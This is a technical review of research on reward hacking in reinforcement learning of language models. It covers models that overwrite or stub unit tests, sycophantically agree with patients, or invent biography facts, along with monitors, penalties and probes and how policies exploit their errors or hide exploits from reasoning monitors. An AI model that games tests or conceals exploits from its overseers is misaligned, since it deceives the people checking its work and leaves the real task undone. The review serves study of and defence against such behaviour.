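In EleutherAI's last experiment, the same starting model turned to exploits on some sets of problems but not others. A more direct test of the theory keeps the exploit the same and changes how much more reward it earns than honest work. Narrowing that gap should slow the exploit's growth, and reversing it should let honest work become dominant.

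### Two models that changed course twice

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose models from just before RLVR became routine, so that any exploits would come from the experiment's training. The rewards matched those of Wong and colleagues. The models could replace run_tests(), although the prompt did not encourage this.

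Both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds. During roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests but gained nothing, because the replacements contained real checks that the model's own program failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that they went back to replacing the tests, this time with functions that printed values and checked nothing, and these exploits dominated the rest of training.

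Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what kind of output passes. The basic theory offers a simpler explanation. Replacing the tests with real checks was common at first but rarely earned reward. Honest attempts earned reward occasionally, and replacing the tests with code that only prints always earned it but was probably rare. Mei and colleagues' three-action example follows the same course. Counting the print-only replacements during the first 25 steps would help decide between the two explanations.

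### Changing the reward for honest work

Wu and Tang first tested whether a shortage of honest reward caused the return to exploits by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B still entered it. Llama-3.2-3B was weaker at programming. After training on the harder problems without the loophole, it solved 6.8% of test problems, compared with 15.2% for Phi-4-mini. Easier problems apparently prevent the return to exploits only if they are easy enough for the particular model.

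The second test is more informative, because changing the problems alters many things besides the reward. Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, and lowered the cap from 50 to 10. With 256 rollouts per step, a cap of 50 takes effect only when about a fifth of them are correct. With a cap of 10, at most 4% of the rollouts can push the policy towards honest solutions, however many are correct. In both models, each lower cap tended to shorten the honest phase and make the exploits appear earlier.

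This is good evidence that the reward for honest work suppresses exploits. But the cap also slows the model's progress on the real task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the current reward for honest work from the effect of how fast that reward improves.

Wong and colleagues also varied difficulty, using three sets of 992 problems. Qwen3-4B initially solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. On the easy set, only six of the ten unmonitored runs turned to exploits. In those six, exploits came to outnumber correct responses about 70 steps later on average. Models trained on the easy set also ended up solving about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

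The theory predicts a delay of about this size. A rare exploit grows in proportion to its advantage, which in a group of sixteen is 1.88 when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and 0.97 when they succeed half the time. It should therefore take nearly twice as long to take over on the easy set. Exploits took over after 80 to 100 steps in the earlier version of the environment, so the expected delay is 75 to 95 steps. The comparison is rough because success rates rise during training. When more responses are correct, it also takes more exploits to outnumber them.

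The runs in which the model never adopted the exploit are harder to explain, since in theory an exploit with a higher reward eventually wins. Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to 800 steps and saw almost no change. Perhaps the model sampled the exploit too rarely in those runs for training to reinforce it much. Or the learning rate may explain the result, because their schedule lowers it towards zero during a run. If it stayed low during the continuation, the extra 400 steps were a weak test of whether the exploit would eventually win.

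*SimHack* reports that ordering problems from easy to hard made the exploit take hold earlier than many other orders did. One possible reason is that the hard problems then arrive together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with an exploit the model has already found. If so, easy problems help only while they are still in the batch.

### Harder tasks also change what a model tries

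Difficulty can affect a model's use of exploits before any reinforcement learning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed exploits in text versions of familiar games and automatically recorded when a model used them. The exploits were a file containing the puzzle's solution and a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, for example, the bug filled in guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word.

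The experiment tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-Codex, without training them. At the easiest level, the models had six guesses in Wordle, three disks in the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle shuffled by five random moves. At the hardest, they had two guesses, seven disks and fifty random moves. Exploits became more common with each increase in difficulty for most models and games. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten attempts, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exploit rate for any one combination.

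Difficulty can thus change both how often the policy tries an exploit during reinforcement learning and how strongly each update rewards the attempt. Under the plain gradient, halving the starting frequency of a rare exploit doubles the time it needs to become common. If Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests half as often on easy problems, that alone could account for the delay that Wong and colleagues found. Their experiment can't separate the two effects. The cap on correct rollouts comes closer to separating them, because the starting model and the problems stay the same.

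Even the effect that Roth and colleagues measured may come from earlier reinforcement, since developers had already trained these models extensively, perhaps on tasks where cheating increased reward mainly when the model was stuck. Exploits can also become more frequent within a single conversation. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with access to the earlier games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always used one again, although its parameters did not change.

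### Making the exploit harder to find

Experiments can also change the exploit. The mildest change makes it harder to find without changing its reward. Roth and colleagues hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many folders. Models used the file less often at each successive level. Two of the five models opened it every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any harder level.

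During training, this kind of obstacle seems to delay the exploit without stopping it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems that contained a hint to the answer. When the hint gave the answer directly, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. When the model needed one, two or three extra reasoning steps to work out the hint, the reward rose more slowly with each added step, but all the runs ended close to 1.0. These curves show reward, not counts of exploits, but they fit the theory that an exploit's starting frequency affects when it wins and its reward affects whether it wins.

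### Removing exploits or penalising them

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared two ways of using a monitor in the earlier version of the LeetCode environment. *Screening* drops flagged rollouts from the update. A *penalty* subtracts 3.0 from their reward, which lowers an exploit's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the reward for a failed program. Each setting had three runs of 200 steps.

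With a monitor that was always right, both methods worked. Exploits stayed near zero with the penalty and reached 0.9% with screening. The models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain why. But exploits and failed overwrites kept rising slowly in the screened runs, even though no exploit contributed to an update. In the later 400-step experiments by Wong and colleagues, exploits took over in four of ten runs with perfect screening.

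They attribute this to the mixed responses, which overwrite the tests but also solve the problem. Screening leaves these responses in the update because they count as correct.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this helps overwriting. Suppose that nearly all rollouts leave the tests alone and solve the problem 20% of the time. In a large group, GRPO then gives a pass an advantage of +2.0 and a failure −0.5. A rare rollout that makes the same honest attempt and also replaces the tests with an empty function receives the following:

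| | If the program works (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite, no intervention | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Overwrite, with screening | +2.0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Overwrite, with the penalty | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Screening hides the failures of programs that overwrite the tests but still counts those of honest programs. Overwriting therefore keeps a positive advantage, equal to its advantage without intervention times the solve rate. At solve rates of 20% to 35%, overwriting should spread three to five times more slowly and take over after roughly 230 to 500 steps instead of 80 to 100. That fits the slow rise in the 200-step runs and the takeover in some of the 400-step runs. Once overwriting is common, every program that doesn't work becomes an exploit.

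This route also depends on shared parameters, because the habit of overwriting the tests must start on problems the model can solve, where the response can still be correct, and then spread to problems it can't. The multiplication experiment shows how far a habit can spread this way. When Li and colleagues trained a shared network by plain gradient descent, the final exploit share ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

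With the penalty, overwriting the tests earns the same reward on average as leaving them alone. The plain gradient then favours the more common behaviour, which at the start of training is leaving the tests alone.

*Countdown-Code* gives independent support for penalties. In its arithmetic game, a flat penalty kept exploits below 20% of responses, while the number of honest solutions rebounded and kept rising. Larger penalties also reduced exploits on programming problems outside the game. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exploit rate fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

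### Monitors that make mistakes

A realistic monitor makes mistakes, unlike the audits in the digit task. Both sets of LeetCode experiments introduced mistakes by flipping some of a perfect monitor's labels at random. A flipped label either lets an exploit keep its full reward or penalises an honest attempt.

If the monitor has accuracy $a$ and honest attempts succeed at rate $s$, the average rewards under a penalty of 3.0 are

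$$r_{\text{exploit}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad r_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

| Monitor | Exploit | Honest attempts that succeed 20% of the time | Honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| 100% accurate | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 50% accurate | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.05 |

Honest attempts earn more than exploits when the monitor's accuracy is above $1 - s/2$, where $s$ is the solve rate. The monitor must be more than 90% accurate at a solve rate of 20%, but only more than 75% accurate at a solve rate of 50%, so easier problems can make up for a weaker monitor.

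In the later experiments, more accurate simulated monitors led to fewer exploits and better programming, as predicted. The three-run experiments fit the prediction less well. With a 90% monitor and a penalty, one of the three runs turned to exploits. One likely reason, which the averages in the table don't show, is that on a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 under this monitor, while an exploit earns 0.8. *Steering RL Training* concludes that the penalty must be large enough to bring the exploit's average reward below that of an ordinary failure. This requires a penalty above 3.0 divided by the share of exploits that the monitor catches, or about 3.3 at 90% and 4.3 at 70%.

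None of the penalty runs with a 70% monitor went above 20% exploits, although the exploit earned more reward than honest work throughout. The runs may have ended too early for the exploit to take over. At a solve rate of 20%, this monitor halves the exploit's lead over honest attempts, from 2.4 to 1.2. It also increases the spread of rewards within a group, and GRPO divides by that spread. Together these effects cut the exploit's growth to about a third, which would delay its takeover to step 240 or later, after the 200-step runs had ended.

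False alarms slow the learning of the real task. With a penalty, a flagged correct solution scores the same as a failure, and the update makes it less likely. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, so the penalty also applies to the parts that were right. Screening only leaves the solution out of the update. At equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But exploits rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

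When false alarms are frequent, screening removes so many rollouts that the few exploits it misses make up a large part of what remains. With few correct solutions left to compare them with, these exploits can take over within a few steps.

Accuracy also combines two errors that have different effects: missing exploits and flagging honest work. In *Steering RL Training*, a language model acting as a judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged still gave some protection but considerably reduced programming skill. When the judge was used to screen rollouts instead, the model turned to exploits in two of three runs. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate. Penalizing the rollouts it flagged prevented exploits in all three runs, a better result than with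 the simulated 90% monitor.

The researchers suggest that the probe detected something that comes before an exploit. If some of its false alarms were on overwrites that weren't full exploits, those false alarms would have helped by penalising the strategy as well as its worst outcome.

Penalties worked less well in later experiments, where Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on other kinds of deception and a judge that didn't know the specific loophole. In most runs with a penalty, the policy still turned to exploits. Simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy did at least as well, so the number of errors can't fully explain this. The real monitors' errors were systematic, and the policy learned to take advantage of them.

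A monitor's effect on the reward gap therefore changes during training. As the policy shifts towards exploits that the monitor misses, a smaller share of exploits is penalised and their average reward rises again. The expected rewards in the table apply to a real monitor only at the start of training. Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with the best judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the standard judge.

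### Penalties that are too strong

A larger penalty should increase the reward advantage of honest work over exploits, and up to a point it did. Wong and colleagues measured the size of the monitor's penalties relative to the other rewards during the first 20 steps. Larger early penalties were associated with fewer runs that turned to exploits or collapsed (correlation −0.65). Half-sized penalties did not stop the exploits at all.

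At the other extreme, some runs ended with very few exploits or honest solutions. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, the model ended up producing almost nothing but incorrect responses in 40% of runs. Many of these were short programs that didn't attempt the problem. The monitor didn't flag them, so the model still received the 0.5 reward for compiling.

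The two-strategy model leaves out this third option, but the same arithmetic explains it. Suppose the monitor wrongly penalises a fraction $f$ of honest attempts by 6.0. Honest attempts then earn $0.5 + 3s - 6f$ on average, which is less than an unflagged failure earns once $f$ exceeds $s/2$. At a solve rate of 20%, a false-alarm rate just above 10% is enough. Only 12 of 670 runs collapsed this way, and nearly all of those involved a monitor.

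### A penalty based on internal activations

Wu and Tang's own remedy, *Advantage Modification*, uses the model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming. They averaged the difference in activations within each pair to get a "shortcut" direction, then scored each rollout by how far its activations lie along it. In the runs with exploits, this score separated exploits from other responses much better than control directions such as verbosity or formality did.

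The method reduces the reward of rollouts that score above their group's average, before GRPO computes advantages. With $z$ for the number of standard deviations above that average and $\alpha$ for the strength, the two versions for a rollout with positive $z$ are

$$r' = r - \alpha z \qquad \text{or} \qquad r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at zero towards 1. Suppose half of a group are exploits and all of them score higher than the rest by the same amount, so that $z$ is 1 for each exploit. Their rewards can then be compared with the exploit rates that Phi-4-mini reached:

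| Version | Reward of an exploit at $z = 1$ | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, $\alpha = 2$ | 1.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplication, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Multiplication, $\alpha = 2$ | −1.62 | 24.9% |

At a strength of 2, the multiplying version turns a positive reward negative, although Wu and Tang describe the method as a discount. It is the only version in the table that gives an exploit less reward than an ordinary failure, which earns 0.5, and the only one that made exploits a minority. This fits well with the rule that a penalty must make an exploit earn less than a failure, but the rule doesn't explain the order of the two middle rows.

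Subtraction also weakens as exploits spread, because the score is relative to the group. When fifteen of sixteen rollouts are exploits, each exploit scores only 0.26 standard deviations above the average and loses about 0.5 of its 3.5 reward. Multiplication at a strength of 2 doesn't have this weakness, because any score above the average removes the whole reward.

Phi-4-mini's honest skill recovered only in part. It solved 1.2% of test problems after training without an intervention and 12.0% with the stronger multiplying version, compared with 15.2% when there was no loophole. A penalty from an outside judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 31.6% exploits and 8.1% solved. The multiplying version also worked on the other models:

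| Model | Exploits, without → with the method | Problems solved, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% → 15.1% | 1.9% → 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% → 18.1% | 11.5% → 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% → 16.0% | 14.0% → 24.5% |

The details of the method warrant some caution. Wu and Tang state that they compute the score from activations at the last token of the prompt. Those activations are the same for every rollout of that prompt, so the scores within a group couldn't differ. The actual computation presumably uses the response. The formula would also remove the whole reward from any correct solution whose score is slightly above average, even in a group without exploits. That should slow honest learning considerably. Yet when there was no loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of test problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

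### Partial rewards

In most of these experiments, changing the relative reward moved the outcome in the predicted direction, and the timing estimates are about right where the data allow a check. Partial rewards are a harder test because they change the reward for an attempt without changing how often attempts fully succeed.

The experiment with partial credit for honest work supports the theory least. Wong and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward for correctness with one proportional to the share of tests passed. A program that fails one test in ten then receives most of the reward, which should reduce the exploit's lead. The first 50 exploits in each run did receive a smaller average advantage, but exploits took over only slightly later, a delay that could be due to chance, and ended up almost as common as under the all-or-nothing reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation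 may have cancelled part of the benefit, since partial credit also makes the rewards in a group more alike.

Partial reward for an exploit fits the theory better. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' questions, with a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's answer. Each question included the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion still earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients, even though correct answers earned twice as much.

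Wong and colleagues call this a suboptimal strategy, but for this model it initially offered more reward than honest attempts. The model at first answered only about 25% of the questions correctly, so an honest attempt earned about 0.25 on average. Agreeing with every suggestion would earn 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, an average of 0.75. An exploit that earns less per success can therefore still earn more on average if it succeeds much more often.

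On an easier set of questions, the model answered 56% correctly. At that accuracy, an honest attempt earned slightly more than agreeing with a wrong suggestion, but less than agreeing with every suggestion. Wong and colleagues combined these easier questions with a monitor that flagged more responses and either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. Both combinations reduced wrong agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the partial reward, and each change contributed.

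The same approach was less reliable for writing biographies, where the reward gave extra weight to detail and the model learned to invent facts. With the judge, the changes reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86 percentage points. With the probe, they reduced it by only 9 points, and choosing easier subjects made the result slightly worse. The probe caught only about 30% of these biographies as they became common, so the model usually still received full reward for inventing facts.

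## Predicting from many runs when exploits become the majority

The theory gives rough estimates of how much a change in the problems will delay an exploit. Someone planning a training run would want a more precise prediction of when exploits will become the majority with particular problems and settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tried to predict the onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits, from smaller, completed runs.

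The data come from 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The runs covered 33 training recipes (combinations of starting model, problem order and settings) and two sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the models could replace run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code that passes the example tests, and passing them earned full reward, so a model could hard-code the expected outputs.

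Each rollout counted as correct, an exploit or other. For the first loophole, a rollout counted as an exploit if it replaced the test function with one weaker than the real tests, even if the attempt failed or the program also solved the problem. The onset is therefore the point when a strategy becomes the majority, which can happen before successful exploits become the majority.

### How the simulator works

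For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, an exploit or something else. It contains no language model. The starting probabilities come from sampling the untrained model 1,024 times per problem. This takes about a million responses, about 20 times as many as a 200-step training run generates, but the same samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from that model.

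At each step, the simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules and randomly draws how many rollouts of each kind they produce. It scores each rollout relative to its group, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to update the probabilities for all the problems. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

The updates act on logits measured relative to "other". If Δ is the change in a logit since the start of training, then, leaving out some smoothing over time,

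$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(m_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

Here η is the learning rate, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the simulator computes the multiplicative term $m$ and the additive term $b$ from the sampled rollouts.

Under the replicator equation, a behaviour's logit changes by its full advantage, however rare the behaviour is. The additive term instead averages advantages over the rollouts the simulator draws. A rare exploit appears in few of them, so the term changes its logit only slightly on average. This makes the term closer to the plain gradient.

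On a single problem, it can even reproduce the plain gradient exactly. With G, H and N for correct responses, exploits and other responses, group scoring changes each logit at the rate $p_k A_k$, where $A_k$ is the average advantage. These three rates add up to zero, so the exploit logit relative to "other" changes at the rate

$$p_H A_H - p_N A_N = 2\,p_H A_H + p_G A_G$$

If the average covers all the rollouts for the problem, the additive term equals this expression when the learned weights are 2 and 1.

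The multiplicative term has no effect at first, because Δ starts at zero. Later, it speeds up or slows down a change in proportion to how far the change has already gone. Neither basic equation has such a term. The term might make up for things those equations hold constant, such as the model's skill at solving the problems.

Rollouts on one problem also affect the others. To model this, the simulator learns a short "sender" vector and a short "receiver" vector for each combination of problem and behaviour. The influence of one combination on another is the dot product of the first's sender vector and the second's receiver vector. This avoids learning a full table of influences, which would need almost four million entries for 992 problems with two behaviours each. These products play the same role as the dot products of scores in a real network.

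Li and colleagues derive an approximate condition for this influence to favour a wrong answer over the correct one. The model gives the wrong answer some probability on each problem, and the fraction of that total that falls on problems accepting the answer must exceed the average pass rate. An empty run_tests() function works on every problem, so it should meet this condition throughout training. An exploit that works on only some problems might meet it early but stop meeting it as the pass rate rises.

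The researchers don't report results for a simulator without the multiplicative or cross-problem terms, so it is unclear how much either adds to the predictions' accuracy, or whether simulating the plain gradient would do as well.

### Predictions and repeated runs

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random problem order. They then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes that varied the problem order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. As a baseline, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other.

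| | Five real runs | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Loss for predicting early onsets | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because exploits never became the majority in most of its runs. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at their last step. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

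The simulator beats the baseline of five real runs partly because, when ten runs are split in half, the medians of the two halves always fall on opposite sides of the overall median. Predicting the overall median would therefore give roughly half the baseline's error, or about 12%. The simulator did about as well as this prediction from all ten runs, even though it was fitted only to a smaller network.

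The baseline also shows how much identical runs vary. The medians of the two halves differed on average by 17% and 28% for two random problem orders, and by 45% when the problems most prone to exploits came last. Larger samples should make runs more alike, but the differences were still 40% with 32 rollouts per problem and 22% with 64. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the same spread in steps is a larger percentage when the onset is earlier.

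A developer who wants to stop training before exploits take over needs to know about the earliest onsets, not just the median. The researchers therefore tested predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset, using a loss that penalises late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. On average, the simulator was hardly better than five real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

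All eight recipes used the test-overwriting loophole and the same pool of problems. For hard-coding, the researchers show simulated and real curves but don't give an error figure. The simulator can predict only exploits that occur in its reference runs and that a detector can recognise. The researchers' detector used the full test suites and reference solutions, which a developer with a flawed verifier may not have. New problems would also need new reference runs, because the learned vectors are specific to particular problems.

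### What brought the onset forward or delayed it

Exploits took over in fewer steps when the model produced more rollouts per problem. The researchers attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare exploit. But going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem also quadruples the rollouts per step, so the model may have produced at least as many rollouts before exploits took over as it did with 16.

Problem order also affected the onset, which came earlier when problems were ordered from easy to hard. The researchers designed other orders by hand to delay exploits and trained on four that did well in simulation. With these orders, the onset took 96.6% more steps on average than with four baseline orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset, a relative gain of 4.7%. Easy-to-hard was one of the baselines, so the delay compared with random order alone may be smaller.

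Across these eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is weak evidence that the simulator can rank similar orders. If all four selected orders had later onsets than all four baselines in both simulation and reality, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the ranking within each group were random.

The simulator also identifies problems where rewarding an exploit is most likely to encourage exploits on other problems. For the top-ranked problem, about colouring a grid, a sample program returned hard-coded answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Removing such problems might delay the onset, but the researchers don't report any runs that test this.

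### Does a higher starting rate mean an earlier onset?

In one comparison in *SimHack*, the policy that initially exploited more often took longer to reach onset. This seems to contradict experiments that varied the starting rate directly. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, more common words generally took over sooner, and in *Countdown-Code*, exploits emerged earlier when they made up more of the demonstrations.

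Those experiments kept the model and the exploit's reward fixed, while *SimHack* compared different policies. Policies can also differ in how often their honest attempts succeed, which affects the exploit's advantage. Under the plain gradient, the time a rare exploit needs to become the majority is inversely proportional to the product of its starting rate and its advantage.

Suppose one policy exploits in 0.2% of rollouts and its honest attempts succeed 80% of the time. In groups of sixteen, a reliable exploit has an average advantage of 0.47. A second policy exploits in only 0.1% of rollouts, but its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, so a reliable exploit has an average advantage of 1.88. The exploit should take over about twice as fast in the second policy, although it starts half as common.

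Failed exploits can also inflate the starting rate, because *SimHack* counts them even though they don't earn the full reward. The exposure measure that Lyu and colleagues used avoids this problem by including the acceptance rate.

The results therefore don't conflict. All else equal, a higher starting rate should make the onset earlier, but the starting rate is a poor way to compare different models or training recipes. Even two policies with the same acceptance rate and exploit share can behave differently if their failures differ, as in the bandit that Moya and colleagues studied.

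The type of exploit also affects when it appears. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared six exploits in training that scores responses against a list of criteria. Exploits based on tone or word choice tended to appear early, while self-praise appeared later. The paper links these differences to how closely each exploit is tied to the task. Its onsets aren't comparable with those in *SimHack* because they depend on both the amount of shortcut behaviour and the gap between the training reward and a clean reward.

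### Predicting which exploits will grow

It can be easier to predict whether an exploit will grow than when it will take over. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied robots trained with reward models that judge camera images, and predicted that an outcome would become more common if its average reward was higher than that of the outcomes it could replace. This rule is close to the replicator equation, which always compares an outcome's reward with the average over everything the policy does.

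One task was to open the middle drawer. The reward model scored opening the wrong drawer far above a typical failure, so the rule predicted that both successes and wrong-drawer failures would increase. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and the untrained policy chose a cube by its position. Stacking the wrong cube therefore competed directly with stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two. The rule needs only rollouts from the untrained policy, but it doesn't predict how long the change will take.

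### Warning signs during training

A run can also provide evidence about its own future. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with three loopholes. The model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or add a file that changed how the tests ran.

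At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it might use. Two other language models scored the answers. The model's ability to judge correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the tests' verdict at step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Exploits reached a sustained rate of 25% at about step 164. The 25% threshold is lower than the 50% in *SimHack*, so the onset of exploits in the two papers isn't directly comparable.

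Beigi and colleagues then combined these three abilities into one score, the share of sample exploits on which the model showed all of them. Among checkpoints with a current exploit rate below 5%, the average rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. The score therefore seems to improve on predictions made from the current exploit rate alone. Part of the gap may still come from differences in the current rate within this group, since under the plain gradient an exploit at 4% grows about eight times as fast, in relative terms, as one at 0.5%.

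A high score is also not enough to predict exploits if they no longer earn reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on complete tests, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the flawed tests, exploits returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps originally. They say this is consistent with the model having kept its ability to exploit. The same difference would also follow from the plain gradient if exploits made up about 0.4% of responses before training, because the exploit rate started at 3% the second time.

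EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to sample reliably. It fine-tuned a copy of the model to exploit, gave the original model the openings of the copy's reasoning, and corrected for how unlikely the original was to write those openings itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about three in a billion, but direct sampling found about three in ten thousand. The method missed most early exploits because they came without reasoning like the copy's.

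The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over just the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't. But the models learned through supervised fine-tuning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that EleutherAI hadn't trained on exploits, so predicting the outcome of a real reinforcement learning run would be much harder.

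## Reports from developers' own training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models and a few hundred rollouts per step, but developers' own runs are much larger. Each training step in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used about 25,000 rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout would appear in about 22% of such steps, compared with 0.3% of steps with 256 rollouts. A large run should therefore rarely miss an exploit by chance if the exploit works on many of the run's tasks.

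### OpenAI's coding run

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an early account of exploits in a frontier model's training, which the LessWrong post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* summarises. The model had to edit partly finished code repositories until all the unit tests passed. When the data-analysis library Pandas produced an error in one repository, the model replaced it with a stub, a dummy file that stands in for the real code. It then did the same to 19 other files until the tests passed.

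OpenAI used a second language model to monitor the reasoning of the model it was training, and this monitor caught many exploits. When OpenAI trained the model against the monitor, the model stopped mentioning its exploits but used them only slightly less often. OpenAI's post describes individual exploits but doesn't compare them with honest solutions to the same tasks, so it can't show which was becoming more common.

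### Anthropic's production environments

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* in November 2025. They trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The environments contained three loopholes, such as exiting before the tests finish, that Beigi and colleagues later used.

In some runs, the researchers described these exploits in the prompt. In others, they first trained the model on synthetic documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts. The model learned to use the exploits and then misbehaved on unrelated tests, and this misbehavior was the study's main subject. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the result is weak evidence of how often a model would find the same exploits by itself.

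### An open replication

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training methods, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with open-weight models. It used two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, and built the three loopholes into competitive programming problems.

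When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested. When the models knew of the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both OLMo models learned to use them in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration mistake produced a third set of runs with both the documents and the prompt, and all four models learned to use the exploits in those runs.

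The difference fits the theory that a policy must sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. After reading the documents, the models mentioned the three exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, but they almost never used them on coding problems without encouragement. Exploits spread in these runs only after Golechha and colleagues enlarged the groups and loosened the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

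They also made the problems harder by keeping ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time, and exploits then appeared more consistently. This agrees with the experiments on difficulty, but it limits what the replication can show about competition, because honest solutions were so rare that exploits mostly replaced failed attempts.

In one long run, the larger OLMo model learned to exploit, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to exploit again, more robustly than before. The basic equations don't predict such a collapse, because in them the average reward only ever rises, and the researchers have no explanation either.

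### Honest-looking reasoning, exploiting code

In the replication, the larger OLMo model still learned to exploit under a KL penalty of strength 0.02, as the theory predicts when the reward gap is large compared with the penalty. The most surprising result was that its written reasoning described an ordinary attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the reasoning usually discussed the exploit.

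In a follow-up from June 2026, UK AISI found the same contrast in three seeds of that model. A single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B showed a weaker contrast. In that pair, a language model classified the reasoning as not matching the code in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly 100% with it, so the penalty can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

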